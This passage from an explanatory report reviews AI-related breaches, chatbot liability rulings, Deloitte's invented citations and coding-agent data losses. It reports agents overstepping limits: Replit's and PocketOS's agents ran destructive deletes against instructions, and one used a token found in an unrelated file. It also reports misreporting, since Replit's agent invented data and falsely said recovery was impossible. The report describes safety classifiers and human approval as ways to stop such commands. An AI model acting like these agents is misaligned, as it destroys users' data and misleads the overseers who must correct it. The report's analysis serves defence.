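Drift held such tokens for its many customers, so a thief who broke into one company could enter all the others. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, investigators from the security firm Mandiant found that the intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded some of its contents. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Mandiant's later summary does not explain it either.

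The thefts from customers ran from about August 8 to August 18, according to the Google advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thief exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google warned that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

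Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, has published an unusually detailed account of how its data was stolen. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce system on August 12, spent several days learning how it was organised, and on August 17 copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23, three days after the intruder's tokens had stopped working. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

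A theft from one vendor could thus spread to the vendor's customers and then to those customers' own customers. Its reach depended partly on what each company kept in Salesforce. The software company Dynatrace, for example, lost only business contact details because it did not use Salesforce for support cases.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Hackers claim they stole 1.5 billion Salesforce records from hundreds of companies* reported that a group calling itself ShinyHunters claimed to have taken 1.5 billion records from 760 companies. The group had reason to exaggerate, and nobody has confirmed the number of records. The website *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* lists 31 companies. Many of them sell security products, including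 Cato Networks, whose researchers later found ReLeak. Security companies may be more willing to disclose a breach, so the list is a poor guide to the other victims.

A similar chain began in 2026 with an AI tool from a small company, Context.ai, that one employee at the website-hosting company Vercel used. Trend Micro dates the start to around February, when password-stealing software infected Context.ai. According to Vercel (2026), an attacker then took over the employee's Google work account and reached Vercel's internal systems, where the attacker could read some customers' stored settings, which can include access keys. Vercel does not say whether it had approved the tool. An unapproved add-on with access to a work account can be worse for an employer than pasted text, because it can keep reading new material long after the employee has forgotten about it.

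### What CodeWall reported about Lilli, and what McKinsey confirmed

McKinsey's staff use Lilli to search the firm's research and to work on projects for clients. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a start-up whose only employee was its founder, Paul Price, had an AI agent look for weaknesses in Lilli. In CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on March 9, Price describes two main faults. Of the more than 200 addresses through which programs could communicate with Lilli, 22 did not require a login. One of these also had a flaw called SQL injection, in which a database treats part of a visitor's input as a command.

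Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database through separate channels, which language models don't have. According to CodeWall, Lilli's programmers had done this for the content of each search but not for the labels attached to the content.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) is only a few sentences long and confirms much less than CodeWall reported. The table also includes what a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times for its article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

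| | CodeWall's report | McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Full read and write access to the live database within two hours | Confirms a vulnerability, without details |
| Repair | All 22 open addresses closed by March 2 | Fixed within hours |
| Chat messages | 46.5 million within reach, stored as plain text | No figure; no evidence that anyone accessed client data |
| Files | 728,000, with sensitive file names | Files stored separately and "never at risk", according to the person close to McKinsey |
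| System prompts | Stored in the same database, where an intruder could have rewritten them | No comment |

CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts conflict less than they seem to. A commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), distinguishes between data an intruder could have reached, data the intruder opened, and data the intruder took away. CodeWall's large numbers mostly cover data it could have reached, while McKinsey's statement is about data an intruder opened. CodeWall did see some live data, including an employee identifier, but it has published no screenshots or other proof of its totals. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended his post before publication. If so, the figures are somewhat more credible, though McKinsey has not publicly endorsed them.

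The claim about system prompts matters most for AI applications. An intruder who rewrote Lilli's system prompts could have changed the advice that some 40,000 people received, without modifying the model or the program code. CodeWall argues that such a change would leave no trace. The commentary calls this too absolute, since a database can record who changes what, and a company can compare its prompts each night with an approved copy. D'Angelo concludes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the AI part of the system increased the possible damage but did not provide the way in. His company sells tools for testing AI applications, which if anything gives him a reason to emphasise the AI part.

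Price told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model use, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. Even an AI agent far below the cyber thresholds in frontier safety frameworks can cheaply find a forgotten address that requires no login. *AI Security 2026* (2026), based on security company Sophos' own investigations, likewise finds that AI mostly speeds up familiar kinds of attack.

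Sears Home Services, like McKinsey, left chat data in an open database. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a researcher found three Sears databases without any password. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI agents. Sears could have limited the exposure by deleting old recordings, even without setting passwords.

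### The controls each case needed

| | Main controls | Who could apply them | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | An approved tool on business terms; limits on consumer chatbots | The employer | Staff use their own phones; the approved supplier loses data |
| Drift | Tokens with few rights that work only from the vendor's addresses; fewer secrets in support cases | The vendor, Salesforce and their customers | A thief works from inside the vendor's own systems |
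| Lilli | A login at every address, safe database queries, separately protected prompts | McKinsey | A flaw that nobody has found yet |

A business contract would have helped Samsung because it restricts how the supplier can retain data and use it for training. It would not have helped Drift's customers, who needed access tokens that were less useful if stolen. They had approved the product, and many were security companies that presumably check their suppliers with some care.

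Making access tokens short-lived, the usual advice, would have given only limited protection because the thief also took refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Replacing all tokens regularly, as Cloudflare now does every week, limits how long a stolen one works. Restricting the internet addresses from which tokens can be used might have been more effective. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and the thief connected from others. If Salesforce had accepted connections only from the known addresses, the stolen tokens would have failed unless the thief had operated from inside Drift.

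Least privilege would have reduced the loss further. A chat agent on the insurer's website may need to create a new contact and look up who handles an enquiry, but it does not need to export every complaint since 2015. Many companies still neglect credentials that belong to programs instead of people. Only 46% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study secured them in their AI work, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

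Requiring a login at all 22 of Lilli's addresses would have kept strangers away from the database flaw, even if nobody had found it. Going through a list of addresses to check for missing logins is much easier than finding an unusual injection flaw. No test of a model's dangerous capabilities would have revealed any of these weaknesses.

### Whether most AI breaches are ordinary access failures

Drift, Lilli, Sears and Vercel all fit the view that AI breaches are mostly old failures of passwords, permissions and web security. People usually support this view with a figure from IBM. Joos (2026) reports in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that 92% of companies with an AI-related security incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. The year before, IBM (2025) reported a figure of 97%, but only 13% of organisations in that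 study had reported such a breach. If the sample was about as large as in 2026, the 97% is based on roughly 80 organisations.

These percentages don't show that the missing controls caused the breaches. Only 40% of all the organisations in the 2026 study applied access controls to AI models and data, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. If access controls made no difference, we would expect about 60% of the companies with AI incidents to lack them. The actual figure was 92%, which suggests a connection. Some of the gap may reflect hindsight, however, since a company that has just had a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate.

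Joos reports, from IBM's data, that attackers got into about one in five affected companies through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. Digital Watch's *Shadow AI and poor governance fuel growing cyber risks, IBM warns* reports that supply-chain compromise, including attacks through outside applications and plug-ins, was the most common cause in IBM's 2025 study, though it could still account for well under half of cases.

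Whether these cases count as access failures also depends on how the term is defined. Lilli had both missing logins and a software flaw. Software flaws are now the most common way into companies and started about 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest study, more than stolen passwords did, according to Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Samsung fits only if the term is stretched, because its staff used access they were supposed to have.

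The known cases probably also overstate the share of ordinary access failures. A stolen token leaves login records, and a company that loses customer data often has to tell those customers. A successful prompt injection, however, may look like an assistant doing its normal work. Ordinary access failures are probably behind most of the large, publicly known data losses from AI applications, but nobody has counted the unpublicised cases well enough to say the same of all AI breaches.

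## Air Canada's chatbot: who answers for wrong output

A company can lose money when its chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, even without an attacker or a leak. The best-known ruling on such a mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay only C$812.02, but the case tested whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people.

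### What the chatbot answered and what the tribunal decided

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in this answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

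Moffatt booked flights in both directions at full price and applied for the reduced fare on November 17, but Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

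Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never submitted them.

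Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Air Canada also had to pay interest and tribunal fees.

Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it had used. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may have come from a badly written or outdated script. If so, the case is a poor example of "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a model invents. Rivers's reasoning applies either way, since he held the airline responsible for both static pages and chatbot answers.

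### Whether other courts have followed

The Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims under C$5,000 and handles about 8,800 disputes of all kinds a year, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. In another case, it described its earlier decisions as persuasive but not binding. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small claims court. Air Canada's weak defence also left open whether a company that could produce a contract term, or records of careful testing, would do better.

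The most similar ruling so far came from a higher court. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held the beauty-treatment company Aesthetify responsible for its website chatbot, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports. When asked, the chatbot had said that the company's two managing directors, doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had that qualification. In reply to further questions, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

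Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the individual answers. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. As evidence, it cited how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a new instruction in the prompt and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The court also held Aesthetify answerable for the outside firm that had built the chatbot. It rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, reasoning that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if they generally distrusted such answers.

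The court did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Its judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and Aesthetify could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) identifies a possible trend towards strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, in the Canadian and German cases. This fits the Hamm case, which was decided under a law against misleading business practices, better than Moffatt's, where carelessness was part of the claim. The practical difference may be small, though, because Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. DLA Piper had found no similar US ruling by June 2026. California passed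 a law in 2025 (AB 316) that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

Courts agree less about services that answer questions on any subject. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling against the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, over a false public claim that a German association received government funding. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts how a Munich court granted a publisher an interim injunction against Google on May 28, 2026, over a false claim in Google's AI-written search summaries that the publisher ran subscription scams. The court, LG München I (2026), treated the summaries as Google's own content.

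Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view in a dispute about trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges expected users to understand that an AI summary draws on other people's websites. Grünecker finds this more realistic, and warns that wide liability could lead search companies to suppress too much. But a publisher falsely accused of fraud in a summary cannot get the source corrected if no source makes the accusation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the Munich court found claims in the summaries that appeared in none of the sources, and thought that victims would have no legal remedy unless the search company was liable.

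In January 2026, a Chinese court ruled against a user who had sued over an AI assistant's false answer. The user, a man named Liang, had asked the assistant about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that when Liang proved the error, the assistant offered him compensation and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The court required proof of fault and concrete damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that the court did not treat the assistant's promise as the company's own.

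The ruling in Liang's case is closer to the Canadian decision than it seems, since Moffatt also had to prove fault and loss. Moffatt asked an airline about its own refund rules and then paid for two flights. Liang asked a general assistant about a campus that its developer did not run and had no special reason to know about. A deployer is therefore in the weakest position to deny responsibility when its chatbot talks to customers about the deployer's own business, even before counting any statutory duties such as those in the EU AI Act.

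### Deloitte's report and the checks that failed

In professional work, wrong AI output often reaches the client under the name of a firm that was supposed to check it. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review its system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Tadros and Karp (2025) write in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte's report, dated July 4, 2025, contained three references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

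A welfare academic noticed errors in Deloitte's report and told a journalist, who contacted the department, DEWR. DEWR then asked Deloitte to reply by the end of the day. E-mails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that the journalist followed up on August 27 with questions about the court cases cited in the report. Deloitte admitted using AI and supplied a corrected version, removing more than a dozen false references and footnotes. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value.

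In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter does not mention AI, which is defensible because a proper review should catch an invented source whether a person or an AI wrote it. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, and anyone can search a published judgment for a quotation. Apparently nobody at Deloitte checked these references, and the department did not catch the errors either. Invented sources are the easiest errors of this kind to find. A reviewer who checks only that each source exists will not notice when the report misdescribes a real study.

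### Why the same error can be trivial or costly

The consequences of a wrong output depend on who reads it, whether they can check it, and what they do next. Suppose the insurer's model produces a text that gives the cancellation period as thirty days, when the customers' contract allows fourteen. A clerk who sees the error in a draft and has the contract open corrects it in seconds. If the same error appears on the insurer's website, customers rely on it, and the insurer must either honour the thirty days or argue with them. If it appears in a leaflet for 50,000 homes, the insurer has to reprint the leaflet.

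The same error rate can also matter more in one product than in another. A chatbot that answers 2,000 questions a month and gets 1 in 200 wrong gives ten wrong answers a month. At £60 each in compensation, they cost the insurer £600, perhaps less than the chatbot saves. But if a model invents 1 in 200 references, and the errors are independent, a report with 140 references has about an even chance of including at least one invented reference. One may be enough to make the client doubt the rest.

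Wrong output sometimes harms people who never used the product, such as the publisher in Munich. An error rate based on users' questions would not measure their losses. Testers therefore need to choose which risks to test for based on the application's context, as testers in Singapore did with finished applications.

### Remedies and their limits

A common remedy is to retrieve the relevant policy from approved sources and tell the model to answer only from that text. This probably prevents many errors, but it may not prevent all of them. Aesthetify told the court in Hamm that its chatbot, which made false claims about the two directors, had drawn only on the company's own web pages and FAQs. The consumer association that sued could not confirm this, though both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claim about the directors. The website had advertised the real specialist titles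 of other doctors at the company, so the model may have given a colleague's title to the directors.

For the few questions where a mistake is expensive, a deployer can have the chatbot display the approved text word for word. Moffatt would have seen the correct rule if the chatbot had shown the text of Air Canada's own page. A link is a weaker safeguard, since Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer even though it included a link to that page.

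If a chatbot hands customers over to staff only when the model is uncertain, it will not do so when the model is confident but wrong. Handing over by topic, for instance whenever a customer asks about a refund, is safer. Staff can also leave out the crucial fact. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chatbot conversation and learned the approximate bereavement fare, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claiming the fare later.

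Review before publication works better for a report than for a live conversation, but Deloitte's case shows that having a procedure is not enough. A firm can make the review harder to skip by having a named person record that they opened each source and found the cited passage.

Aesthetify's word filter stops the false claim, but it presumably also blocks true answers about doctors who hold a specialist title, and it could miss the false claim when it is worded differently.

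These cases show how each remedy can fail, but to learn how often, a deployer has to check a sample of its own conversations and count complaints. It also needs to respond to complaints promptly. Grünecker reads the Munich judgment as suggesting that once a company is notified, it may have to check the disputed output against its sources, even if the error is not obvious. Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's error but still refused the refund. Deneys' *Company is liable for chatbot miscommunications, holds Canadian tribunal* notes that the chatbot later disappeared from the airline's website.

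### Why frontier tests do not look for this failure

Frontier tests check models for dangerous abilities, and a chatbot needs none of these to give a wrong answer about an air fare. Like the insurer's bad refund, Moffatt's loss also didn't meet OpenAI's criteria for a risk worth tracking, because it was too small and the kind of mistake was not new.

Even a developer that wanted to include errors like the Air Canada chatbot's in its frontier tests would struggle to mark the answers. The right answer about bereavement fares depends on Air Canada's current rules, and a developer cannot collect the rules of every company that uses its model. Developers do separately measure how often their models make false statements in general, and those averages can help a deployer choose a model. But a model with an excellent score will still give the wrong cancellation period if an insurer's search fetches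 last year's contract.

The insurer therefore has to run its own test. It can list the questions whose answers lead customers to act or spend money, ask the responsible department to write the correct answers, and repeat the test whenever the model, system prompt or policy changes. The court in Hamm thought Aesthetify should have foreseen before launch that patients would ask about its doctors' qualifications. Asking the chatbot that question a few times might have revealed the mistake.

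## Replit and later cases: coding agents that destroyed company data

A coding agent can do harm directly because it runs commands on the computers and databases where a company keeps its work, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only after someone relies on it. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. A third case, an outage in December 2025 involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro, is disputed. None of the three cases involved an attacker.

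### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding", which means building software through conversation with an AI, and liked it so much that he ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He then told Replit's agent to freeze the project and change nothing without his permission. On July 18, he reported that it had deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

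Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages. In those messages, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission because it "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A log could confirm the commands, but the stated reason is much less reliable, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command.

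The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, restored the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said that rollbacks reverse database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. A less persistent customer might have accepted it and started over.

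Lemkin wrote that even before the deletion, the agent had covered up faults with invented data and false reports. It had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, although he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to. On July 20 he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately. He concluded that Replit and similar products gave users "no way to enforce a code freeze".

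Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the same day that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use, and called this unacceptable. According to NDTV, he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also announced that it would improve its rollback system, add a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat, and separate development databases from production ones. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze while working in development deletes test data instead of live data. Replit introduced the separation first for new applications, as a trial version, and planned to extend it to all users later.

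### PocketOS and the stray token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production data. On April 24, 2026, the company's coding tool, Cursor, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

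To do this it needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion. Railway's programming interface carried out the command without requiring confirmation, deleting the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. When customers came to collect cars the next day, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

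Railway recovered the data that weekend. Its chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. By then, PocketOS had waited more than 30 hours without knowing whether recovery was possible.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the deletion but differs on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, though he concedes Railway made it too easy to create a broad one by accident. Crane also thought the only recent backups had been deleted with the volume. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable,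 but Railway kept separate off-site copies for disaster recovery.

When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data. This delay would have helped PocketOS, but it did not apply when a program sent the same command. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, after another customer lost a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions by programs.

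### Kiro and Amazon's reply

The Financial Times reported in early 2026 that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told reporters it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It denied the newspaper's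 claim that a second event had affected AWS.

These accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon has not published a log or denied that Kiro issued the command, and the newspaper's account is consistent with a badly configured role. Gizmodo objects that an agent made the error in this case, even if a person could have made the same one. If the outage required both the broad role and the agent's choice, calling one of them the cause is partly a choice about whom to blame. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the engineer.

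A similar dispute followed outages in Amazon's retail business in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. It has also said that it sees no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To check this, outsiders would need the number of changes made with and without agents, and how many of each led to an incident.

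### How a routine task ends in a deletion

The PocketOS case shows the mechanism most clearly. The agent could obtain a credential with far more power than its task required. Nothing separated the test system from live data, so a mistake during test work could destroy live data. When the agent met an obstacle, it tried to get past it with a delete command, which the hosting company carried out immediately. The agent had written instructions not to take destructive steps, but no software checked the command against them.

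| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | Agent could change the live database | Token valid for the whole account | Engineer's role broader than expected |
| Test and live systems | No automatic separation of databases | One token reached both | Not public |
| Destructive step | Deleted the database | Deleted a storage volume | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment |
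| Written instruction | Freeze on all changes | Rules against destructive commands | None reported |
| Recovery | Rollback | Railway's off-site copies | Method not public |

Restricting a coding agent's permissions protects data more reliably than instructing the agent not to delete it. Suppose the insurer uses a coding agent to tidy its claims database and instructs it in the system prompt never to delete a claim. The model reads this instruction together with program code, error messages and the day's task, and it usually complies. If it complies 999 times out of 1,000, and deleting a claim looks like a convenient solution twenty times a week, the insurer will lose a claim about once a year. If the insurer instead gave the agent a database account with no right to delete, the model might still issue the command once a year, but the database would reject it.

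The effect of an instruction also depends on its wording. The rule that PocketOS's agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. A sensible engineer would have understood that deleting a database is worse, and the agent acknowledged this in its message, but only after the deletion. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

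A setting meant to restrict an agent may be little more reliable than a written instruction. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user of Cursor's planning mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from making changes, told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged this and ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team called it a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Buyers therefore need to check whether a "read-only" mode actually removes the agent's access.

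Permissions have limits too. A rule such as "delete only the duplicates" is hard to express as a permission, and an agent that has to clear out test records needs some right to delete. People also set permissions wrongly, as Amazon says happened with Kiro. Limiting the agent's own account would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent used a credential with broader access that it found in a file. Least privilege for an agent therefore has to cover every password and token it can read, including those its owner did not mean to give it.

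### Controls that would have limited the damage

The insurer can start by running its coding agent on a copy of the claims database filled with invented customers, on a machine that holds no keys to the live system. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a browser sign-in with short-lived tokens, so that no long-lasting token is stored in a file. To freeze changes, the insurer can remove the agent's write access until the freeze ends. Lemkin had no way to do this and could only repeat his instructions to the agent.

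Some work has to be done on the live system, where irreversible steps need a different safeguard. Crane wants them to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to production. Prisma, which makes database tools, has its software refuse the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents, but this works only if the software detects the agent. Railway's delay applies to everyone, so it does not depend on detecting agents, and it gives people two days to notice a mistake and reverse the command.

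Backups help only if an agent cannot delete them with the same credential it uses to delete the data. The insurer could keep a nightly copy with another provider, under an account that no agent or developer uses in daily work. It could also restore the copy to a spare machine every few months to check that it works. The insurer would then lose at most a day of claims, whereas PocketOS at first thought it had lost three months of data.

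Logs matter more with agents than with ordinary programs because an agent also writes its own account of events, which can be wrong. Replit's agent produced false reports before the deletion and a false statement about recovery after it. The insurer should keep the database's own record of commands where the agent cannot edit it. After a deletion, staff should first stop the agent because, according to Abdelwahab, an agent that has made a mistake tends to carry on and may make things worse while trying to repair it. They should then consult the database's record and call the hosting company.

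### Whether people still read approval requests

People who answer a coding agent's approval requests all day stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Asking a person to approve each command seems the safest arrangement, and it was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time.

The best available figures on how people review coding agents' approval requests are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of requests, but most commands are harmless and deserve approval. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never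 ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Even the early figure is low, so fatigue within a session explains only part of the failure. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful if their own data had been at risk. They may also have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

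Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught 6, so adding routine human approval would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests but notes that it still misses 11%. That rate would be poor if the classifier were a live database's only protection.

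People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This suggests that they read the plans, but it does not show that they would spot a dangerous one, because they may have rejected many as a matter of taste. An insurer could let the agent work freely on a copy of its data and require approval only for changes to live data. The request should state in plain words what will be deleted, because a message such as "Delete 48,212 claims from the live database" is harder to overlook than a line of code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

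### Small losses of control or ordinary operations failures

Some people see these incidents as small instances of loss of control, a frontier risk that developers track. The agents took drastic steps that nobody had requested, in two cases against explicit instructions. Replit's agent also gave false information that could have stopped the user from repairing the damage. PocketOS's agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it, and a more capable agent would presumably be better at finding one. On this view, the harm was small only because the agents had limited access.

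Others consider these incidents ordinary operations failures. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames tools that make catastrophic commands available. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, treats the poorly supervised agent as only one of the causes in the PocketOS case. Tokens with excessive permissions and backups stored beside the original data were dangerous long before AI agents, and a tired engineer or a faulty script could have caused the same loss. No one lost the ability to stop these agents. Replit's agent acknowledged the deletion, which fits poorly with a plan to conceal it, and its claim about recovery may have been a mistake. Its invented data and reports look more like concealment, but screenshots cannot establish a motive.

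The operations view better explains the size of the damage. At Replit and PocketOS, separate systems or narrower access would have protected the live data whatever the agent did, and by Amazon's account the same is true of Kiro. But this view does not explain why the agents issued these commands. PocketOS's agent put together a new series of steps to get around an obstacle, whereas a faulty script repeats its programmer's error. Abdelwahab, whose company has good reason to treat the incident as a settings problem, also writes that an agent's actions are less closely tied to its instructions than a human operator's are.

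Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security, and calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely. Reports continue to appear. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season in October 2026, weeks before its release. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) notes that monitoring and controls were also weak in the more serious incidents of 2026, in which agents acted outside their test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

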